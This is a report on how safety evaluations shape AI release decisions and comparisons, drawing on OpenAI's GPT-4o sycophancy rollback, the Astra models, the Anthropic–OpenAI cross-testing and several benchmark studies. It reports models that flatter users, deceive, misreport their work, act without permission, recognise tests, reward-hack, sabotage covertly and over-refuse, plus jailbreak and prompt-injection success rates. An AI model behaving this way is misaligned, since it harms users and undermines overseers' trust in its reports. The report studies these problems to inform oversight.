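MLCommons says that a good grade does not make a chatbot safe. It describes the tests as having only "negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal serious weaknesses but cannot rule them out. The uncertainty around a score can span more than one grade, mostly because of the grader, so a buyer should not choose between two chatbots based on a one-grade difference near a boundary. Developers can also keep their systems out of the results. MLCommons names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that are missing from its French results because their developers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results.

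The benchmark's core had changed little by mid-2026. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), but MLCommons still labelled the safety benchmark itself v1.0, and it still tested only single exchanges. Support for Chinese and Hindi was in development, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes further work on AI agents and images.

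MLCommons is addressing skilled attackers with a separate jailbreak benchmark, which was still a draft (version 0.5). It reuses AILuminate's hazards and grading and measures how much a system's safety drops under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety performance dropped for every model tested this way, including several frontier models with Good or Very Good grades.

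## How the choice of tests shapes release decisions

MLCommons publishes the violation rates that correspond to each AILuminate grade. Release decisions are harder to follow, because outsiders usually learn the outcome and some of the scores but not how the company weighed them. OpenAI's release decisions from 2025 and 2026 are among the best documented. The company has described several of them, and journalists have questioned its staff about some.

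### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

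A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company had reviewed the update. The review had four parts:

- **Offline evaluations** used fixed datasets to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- **Spot checks**, which staff called "vibe checks", had experienced model designers talk with the new version at length and judge whether it behaved as it should.
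- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier, OpenAI added red teaming and tests for severe harms such as help with biological weapons.
- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

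OpenAI was also developing tests for deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but used them mainly to track progress. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

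The New York Times gave a different account of the testers' warning, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it as a test finding. If the team did name the problem, OpenAI could have checked the warning before launch by testing the update on a few dozen prompts that invite flattery.

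The A/B test was a poor check on sycophancy because it judged the model partly by the same kind of user rating that had been rewarded in training. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and also do better in a test that counts those ratings.

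OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full release. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored March version was also among those that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

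### A missing test and a rule that favoured numbers

This launch resulted from two separate faults: OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it followed its numbers when they conflicted with its testers' judgement.

OpenAI could have included a sycophancy test in its battery. Its Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Georgetown Law also points to two public datasets for testing it. A simple rule-by-rule check of the battery against the Model Spec would have shown that a sycophancy test was missing.

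Adding this test would not have corrected the decision rule. The next unmeasured fault, perhaps a tendency to make users feel guilty for ending a conversation, would again have reached the decision-makers only as a tester's impression. If OpenAI had changed only the rule, the testers' doubts could have delayed the update without any new test. But testers can be wrong, and a company that cancelled every update somebody disliked would release very few. A more workable rule would require the company to find the cause of experts' doubts before launching.

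It is less clear whether a sycophancy test would have changed the outcome if OpenAI had only tracked the result. The testers would have had a measurement to support them in a discussion that relied mostly on numbers, and everyone would have known to look for sycophancy. But a result that was only tracked could not block a launch, and the A/B results would still have been good. Without an agreed limit, someone could have argued that a little more flattery was acceptable in exchange for a friendlier chatbot.

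Whether a test would have delayed the launch probably depends on how large the increase in sycophancy was. Ordinary users noticed the change within two days, so a reasonable test would probably have shown a large increase, which might have been enough to delay the launch. A tracking test would have been less likely to stop a gradual change. If a test found sycophancy in 10%, 14% and 18% of answers from three successive versions, each step might look acceptable, although the rate had nearly doubled. Even a blocking test would allow this if it only required each version to be about as good as the last. A fixed limit on sycophancy would prevent it, much as the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to.

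OpenAI promised to correct both faults. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that could block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on approximate measurements or human judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised an early testing phase for volunteers in some cases, and notes on known limitations with each update. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that outsiders still could not verify the corrections. OpenAI had not published who approved the April update or what score would have caused it to fail.

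### The October 2025 additions

The sycophantic update was one of several events that drew OpenAI's attention to its users' mental health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the concern to 2020, when employees worried about people becoming attached to Replika, a companion chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. In March 2025, Altman and other executives began receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

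OpenAI could not see how common these conversations were. At the time, its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of distress. In April a California teenager, Adam Raine, took his own life after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and in August his parents sued OpenAI. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These reports do not establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

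OpenAI released GPT-5 in August without a benchmark for severe mental health symptoms other than suicide and self-harm, but said in the system card that it was working on better tests. On 27 October, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that, for future models, OpenAI would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its "standard set of baseline safety testing", which already included suicide and self-harm.

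OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the two new test sets. One checks for answers that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The other covers conversations in which the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. An AI model grades the answers against OpenAI's policies. OpenAI later ran both sets on the August model, which scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health, where 1 is best. An updated model, released on 3 October, scored 0.976 and 0.926.

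More than 170 clinicians helped with this work by writing ideal answers, analysing and rating the models' answers, or giving general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the new model with GPT-4o by reviewing over 1,800 answers. OpenAI summed up the overall improvement as a 65% to 80% reduction in answers that fell short of its desired behaviour. That claim comes from estimates of real use, and the company's other measurements gave different figures:

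| Area | Reduction in real use, compared with August GPT-5 | Reduction on difficult automated tests, compared with August GPT-5 | Reduction in clinicians' reviews, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The figures for the automated tests are calculated from the pass rates in OpenAI's announcement. On mental health, for example, failures fell from 73% of conversations to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The clinicians' figures are not directly comparable with the others because they are based on a comparison with a different older model. The new model did better on every measurement, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the method.

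The largest reductions warrant caution. The new sets, part of OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, focus on existing models' failures, so the August model started with a low score. OpenAI also used the same detailed definitions of good and bad behaviour to train the model and to measure its progress. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so some answers that pass may still seem wrong to a psychiatrist. A reduction in undesirable answers also does not show how many fewer users came to harm.

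An A/B test would be unlikely to reveal this kind of danger. OpenAI estimated in the announcement that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 10,000 typical users tried the new version in an A/B test for a week, about seven would be in this group, and even if the model made all seven worse, their ratings would barely affect the average. A test made up of difficult conversations can include hundreds of such cases before release.

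OpenAI did not say whether a poor score on either new set would block a release. It later released GPT-5.1 Thinking with a slightly lower emotional reliance score than GPT-5 Thinking, though its results in real use had improved. The October update had a hallucination rate of 0.52 on about 4,000 factual questions, up from 0.49, a rise probably too large to be chance. OpenAI had promised in May to treat hallucination as a blocking concern, but evidently not every increase would stop a launch.

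Increasing usage was still a goal. Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an October memo to employees set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Staff can cite results from the new tests to argue against pursuing such a target, but the results will affect a release only if the people deciding on it give them enough weight.

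### Astra and the danger that tests could not rule out

OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model before tests had given a definite answer about the model's hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on results only a few days old, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use in which the model could take actions. It also began testing its safeguards on the assumption that they might have to protect a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of hacking concerns.

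OpenAI took precautions with Astra because this uncertain result raised a serious possibility of danger, whereas in 2025 it had not let vague doubts delay a GPT-4o update that had good scores. The difference is reasonable given what the company knew, because a mistaken alarm about Astra would have caused some weeks of delay, while a missed danger could have led to attacks on important computer systems. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it could have kept running Astra under weaker controls until 1 September, when it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

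OpenAI could not reach that conclusion from its existing tests alone. Astra scored 100% on an established hacking benchmark, but the company worried that the model might have already seen some of the material. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from recently disclosed flaws and asked experts to assess the model on well-protected systems.

Some of the summer's delays had causes other than these tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The company estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of the Critical finding from that of the break-in, because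 both led OpenAI to strengthen the same kinds of protection.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning, despite the model's Critical rating. Because of the rating, OpenAI needed evidence before the release that its safeguards would stop people from misusing Astra and would contain the model if it acted without permission. In tests that tried to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the remaining 8.5%, OpenAI relied on other protections, including automated filters and limited access to the most advanced functions. OpenAI judged that together these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it did not give a numerical estimate of that risk.

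The evidence on unauthorised actions included a new honeypot test based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the planted bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same evaluation, possibly because it counts different runs or actions. OpenAI added this test only after its models had broken into another company's systems, just as it had added the mental health tests after users had come to harm.

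### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI stopped a release because of how a model tended to behave. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped its plan to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had fallen short in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use external tools when this could be unsafe.

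Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify. The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

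In April 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress. By September 2026 poor results on deception could help stop a flagship release, so these tests had become blocking evaluations in practice. It is less certain that they had a fixed pass mark, because Jain's remark about a trade-off would also fit managers deciding that the model's faults outweighed its gains.

Political pressure may also have influenced OpenAI's decision. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes a Senate hearing on rogue AI planned for that week and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release the model, since its annual developer conference was a day away and Anthropic had just launched a competing model. Without the hearing and the motion,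 the same poor test results might have had less effect.

OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had faulted GPT-6.1 Astra partly for how it described its work to users. But GPT-6.2 Astra's descriptions of its work more often left out obstacles it had encountered, according to its system card, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

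OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while it investigated the omissions. The release may have been consistent with the September decision if the new model's reports were less misleading, or if the model was much better at staying within its permissions. But press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't include its scores or the level it needed to reach, so readers can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models.

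### How a test's status affects the argument

These decisions differed partly in who had to persuade whom. The table shows how who must persuade whom depends on what tests exist and how the company treats their results.

| Status of the test | What the decision-makers know | Who has to make the case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Only what individual people happen to notice | Whoever wants to delay, without a measurement | Sycophancy in April 2025 |
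| Tracking | Whether a problem has become more common | Whoever wants to delay, with a measurement | Deception in April 2025 |
| Blocking | Whether the model has met a required standard | Whoever wants to release | Deception in September 2026, at least in practice |
| Unable to exclude a severe danger | That the danger remains possible | Whoever the decision rule assigns this task | Astra's hacking ability in August 2026 |

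Any test, even a blocking one, can produce the result in the last row. In tests of GPT-6.2, according to Infobae, no model solved any of the 15 hardest hacking challenges, which involved fully protected targets. This is reassuring, but even if the 15 were representative, the true success rate against such targets could still be as high as about 18%. A team needs to decide before testing what it will do if the result doesn't rule out a serious danger. If its rule covers only results that prove the danger, a small or easy test will make release more likely because it cannot prove much.

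Letting a test block a release helps only if the test measures the right thing and the standard for passing is strict enough. For example, the GPT-4o update would have passed a sycophancy test that checked only whether users liked the model.

### What would have happened with other tests

Nobody has seen OpenAI make the same release decision with two different batteries. A sycophancy test could plausibly have delayed the GPT-4o update, but the launch also depended on the A/B results and on how much the people in charge trusted their testers. Comparing that launch with the GPT-6.1 Astra decision does not isolate the effect of the tests either, because in the 17 months between them OpenAI's models became far more capable, its agents broke into other organisations' systems, and governments began to pay closer attention.

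The known cases are also a biased sample. The GPT-4o update became public because users complained, and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision because a newspaper reported it. There may be no public record of a test that delayed another model for a week while engineers corrected a fault, or of a harmful model that passed its tests and whose effects nobody traced back to it. These cases therefore cannot show how often a battery prevents a bad release.

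Running new tests on old models only partly shows how the choice of tests affects release decisions. When OpenAI retrospectively tested the August version of GPT-5, the model scored 0.273 on mental health, which showed that a test of this kind could have revealed a serious weakness before launch. The result could not show whether OpenAI would have delayed GPT-5, released it with a warning or decided that the test was too hard.

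A developer could study how a test affects release decisions by repeating past decisions as an exercise. It would give several groups of managers the files on ten earlier releases, remove one test's results from half of the files at random, and ask each group which models it would release. If the groups approved 80% of the releases without the sycophancy results and 50% with them, the test would have affected their judgement. The managers would need to have taken no part in the original decisions, so that they did not already know the outcomes. They would also be under less commercial pressure than the people who made the real decisions, so the exercise might overstate how readily a company would act on a bad result.

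## How the battery directs attention, training and comparisons

Besides informing release decisions, a battery leads developers to work on the problems it measures, and outsiders use its results to compare companies. The closest thing to an experiment on such comparisons was in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models.

### Two batteries, six models

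Both companies tested the same six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each used its in-house tests with few changes and relaxed some of the external filters on its own models so that the other could test them. Both published their results on 27 August 2025.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's report, mostly covers how models tend to behave in long simulated situations. An AI agent invented the situations and played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model had taken part. The topics included sycophancy, help with misuse, self-preservation and whistleblowing, where a model reports its own operator to outsiders.

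OpenAI (2025) tested whether models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals), hallucinate, scheme (which includes lying and deliberately underperforming), and keep to their operator's instructions when a user tries to override them. For scheming, it ran each model 100 times in each of 13 scenarios.

The reports give different answers to some of the questions a reader might ask:

| Question | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
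|---|---|---|
| Which models refuse too often? | o3, in about 4% of extreme scenarios; Sonnet 4 did so in under 1% | The Claude models, which declined up to 70% of factual questions |
| Which models help with harmful requests? | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 most readily | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 most readily |
| Which models flatter users? | All except o3, to some degree | No test reported |
| Which models avoid stating false facts? | No test reported | The Claude models, largely by declining to answer |
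| Which models scheme least? | No figures, because the scenarios often went wrong | o3 and Sonnet 4 |

Someone who read only Anthropic's report would conclude that o3 is the most prone to excessive refusal, while someone who read only OpenAI's would conclude that Claude is. Both can be right, because the companies counted different things. Anthropic counted refusals of low-risk requests, such as routine cybersecurity work. OpenAI asked factual questions with web search switched off and counted how often the model declined to answer.

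Whether declining to answer is a fault depends on how the model is used. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets half of them wrong. Both are right half the time when they answer, but the cautious model makes 35 fewer false statements and gives 35 fewer correct answers. A law firm might prefer the cautious model, while a quiz writer who checks every answer might prefer the other. OpenAI found a similar pattern on one of its two hallucination tests, where o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, but the Claude models answered far less often.

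The gaps in the table matter as much as the disagreements. Anthropic found that Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed to be having delusions. OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o only weeks before the exercise, but its report contains no test comparable to Anthropic's, so its readers would not learn this about Claude.

The finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are easier to misuse than o3 deserves the most confidence because it held across two different batteries. The two teams that ran them used different prompts and graders and had different commercial interests.

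The tests' origins also affected the comparisons. OpenAI's staff had found some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, so Claude's good results on them were unsurprising. Anthropic had built its tool-use format for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to how capable the models were in general when run with the team's software, which discarded their hidden reasoning between turns. Anthropic also ran Claude without extended reasoning in its main test, while OpenAI usually turned reasoning on. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did better with reasoning off.

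Both companies therefore warned against exact comparisons, but outsiders made them. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, although Anthropic had written "as well or better".

The main benefit for the companies was seeing tests they would not have chosen. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and of "bizarre" behaviour covered areas it does not prioritise. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore all the useful scenarios. They still expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because of the organising involved, and they think publishing test materials is easier to scale.

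### What public tests and release reports cover

If every developer draws on the same public benchmarks, all of them may miss the same dangers. To examine this, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into 13 capabilities and nine propensities listed in the EU's code of practice. They chose the benchmarks mainly from those that five large developers use, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, the bias test discussed earlier. Human experts labelled 597 of the questions, and the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

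Five categories had no questions at all: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with them. The first three are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Prandi and colleagues then combined the categories into the Code's four specified risks:

| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions | What the questions mostly test |
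|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | False statements and bias; only 642 test manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 3,396 | 1.7% | General harmful or unlawful tendencies; only 17 test knowledge of such threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Unlawful tendencies; only 31 test hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment, mostly through exam questions on ethical theory |

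The 88.2% figure is misleading because Prandi and colleagues count a question towards manipulation if it tests whether a model states falsehoods, and they treat a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a falsehood. Questions that directly test manipulation, persuasion or deception make up 0.3% of the total, so the public benchmarks in the study barely cover any of the four risks.

The low counts are uncertain too. If only 17 of 194,955 questions concern weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the agreement scores can't show how well the sorting model recognises such questions. The six benchmarks also exclude SecureBio's biology tests, which the study lists as in use at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they contain no tests of agents at work. Anthropic's covert sabotage test, which it ran on OpenAI's models that same summer, measures the ability to evade oversight. The study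 shows that a developer who relied on these public question sets would miss most of the Code's risks, though developers may test for those risks in other ways.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied what developers and outsiders report on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They scored each report on each topic from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation).

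Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The third-party average is somewhat inflated, because Reuel and colleagues found many of those papers by searching for evaluations of these topics, whereas they scored developers' reports whether or not they covered the topics. Still, third-party evaluations scored higher on all seven topics. Third parties cannot supply everything missing from developers' reports, since only the developer knows how much energy a training run used or what it paid its data labellers. Only 8% of the developers' reports included any information about data-labelling work.

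Reporting on the environment has declined. The average score was 2.25 for the four models from the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 from the same quarter of 2025. Different companies released models in those two periods, but the researchers also found declines within companies. Meta, for instance, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent one. These scores measure how much a developer disclosed, so a developer with a low score may have run a test and kept the result private.

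Interviews with ten people at for-profit and nonprofit developers suggest why some topics receive more attention than others. One interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies find sensitive content easier to understand and measure than the other topics, which seem "fairly nebulous". Sensitive content was also the topic that the reports covered most consistently. A third said companies avoid the environment because it has become a touchy subject. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

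Outside evaluators mostly test popular models, so American models get the most scrutiny, followed by Chinese ones. A government that wants to use a less popular model may find almost no independent evidence about it.

### A government's choice of dimensions

Governments can direct attention through the comparisons they commission. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

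- **Performance:** The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost:** One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- **Security:** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as American frontier models. Under a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
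- **Censorship:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- **Adoption:** Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

These dimensions largely follow CAISI's instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan, which were to evaluate advanced Chinese models and to assess international competition, the adoption of foreign AI, security vulnerabilities and foreign influence. A team tasked with finding the models most dangerous to the public would probably have chosen other dimensions, such as how much each model helps with biological weapons, which the announced findings don't cover.

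The security results are the most useful part of the evaluation. A difference between 94% and 8% is very unlikely to be chance, and a company planning to build an agent on DeepSeek can act on it. The other dimensions are easier to criticise. The cost claim is based on only one of the four American models. CAISI measured how often models repeat Chinese party narratives, but announced no results on American political narratives, so its findings can't show which country's models are more slanted overall. Adoption does not measure safety. The announcement lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags, then presents the rapid growth in adoption as a reason for concern, so both low and high adoption would have counted against the company.

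The US government used the results to promote American AI. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests don't support a conclusion that broad, because all three foreign models tested came from one company.

CAISI has continued to test Chinese models. In November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a Moonshot AI model, and a 2026 evaluation covered DeepSeek V4. For V4, NIST lists nine benchmarks in five capability areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

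The V4 results show that the choice of benchmark can change a comparison considerably, even within one area. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 74%. On PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 78% and 44%. An evaluator using only the public test would have reported a gap of 7 points, and one using only PortBench a gap of 34. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek trained on material from the public test, or because PortBench requires skills that V4 lacks. Across areas, the choice of benchmark can also change which model leads. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 5 points on one mathematics test but trailed it by 16 on PortBench.

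### How a published measure changes behaviour

People who know they will be judged by a number often change what they do to improve it. The classic study, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how American law schools responded to the annual rankings in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. It describes schools that shifted money into scholarships for applicants with high admission-test scores and into brochures for the people elsewhere who rated them. Some schools moved students with low scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count. Others gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs in time for the employment figures.

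Many deans thought the rankings were poor measures but could not ignore them, because applicants and employers used them. A small drop in rank could also become self-fulfilling, because if good applicants went elsewhere, the school would have lower scores to report the following year.

AI developers could respond to a published safety test in similar ways. They could train on its questions, move staff from risks it leaves out to risks it covers, or pursue small improvements that raise their rank without making users safer. The evidence for these effects varies:

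| Effect | Evidence from AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training on benchmark material | OpenAI's GPT-4 report confirms that training included data from mathematics benchmarks, according to Prandi and colleagues | Shown for capability tests |
| Training towards a safety test's criteria | OpenAI used the same definitions to train and grade its October 2025 model on mental health | Shown in one case, though any distortion of the score is unmeasured |
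| Less effort on risks that bring no reward | Developers' interviews and the decline in environmental reporting | Suggested |
| Changes made only to gain rank | No direct evidence, although some developers have kept their systems out of AILuminate's results | Inferred from law schools and similar cases |
| Safer models because of public comparison | Improvements after tests, with other possible causes | Not shown |

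Training towards a test can help users, for example when clinicians have written a good definition of how a chatbot should respond to someone with delusions. It becomes a problem when the score improves more than the behaviour. Suppose a model's failures fall from 60% to 10% on the published test but only from 60% to 40% on new questions about the same danger. The model has become safer, but most of the improvement on the test did not carry over to new questions.

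A new test's effect on developers' effort is harder to isolate, because the events that lead to the test usually create other pressures too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published its first sycophancy evaluations and reported that the model was substantially less sycophantic. The new tests may have helped, but so may the embarrassment over GPT-4o's sycophancy. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 was better than Opus 4 on misuse and somewhat better on sycophancy, but did not claim that the exchange with OpenAI was responsible.

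The law school comparison also has limits. AI developers can retrain a model much faster than a dean can change how a school behaves, so they can more easily fix a real fault, but also more easily fit the model to a test. Law school rankings mostly affect reputations and money. AI developers also face lawsuits and regulation if a model causes serious harm, so a good rank helps them less if the model is dangerous in use.

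### The Frontier Hazard Tracker and competition on safety

The same pressure can benefit the public if the tests are good. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says evaluations cannot show with confidence that a system is safe, but are a critical part of encouraging developers to make it safer. It also says independent evaluators have no conflict of interest when they choose which risks to test.

Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker compares models on 17 benchmarks, including 12 new tests that Gray Swan developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. The benchmarks' subjects include manipulative design, ideological bias and excessive use of tokens (the units of text a model processes), according to iAfrica, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race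 to the top" on safety.

The early results iAfrica reports vary widely. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) were far higher. Other Google models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

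Differences near the top of the table may mean little. With 25 equally weighted scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single unusual scenario could therefore explain the gap between Anthropic's models and GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%.

Large gaps like this are the best argument for public comparison. When one developer's model almost never cheats, customers can ask why another's does, and that developer can't plausibly claim that nobody knows how to prevent it. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI made a similar case when it ranked how well four leading models resist jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports hundreds of attacks that unlocked whole categories of dangerous requests on two of the models and none on the other two, and argues that existing engineering could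 prevent the failures.

FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for every frontier model. Such a standard gives developers less reason to chase small gains in rank, because a model either withstands the listed attacks or does not. But developers may stop improving a model once it passes.

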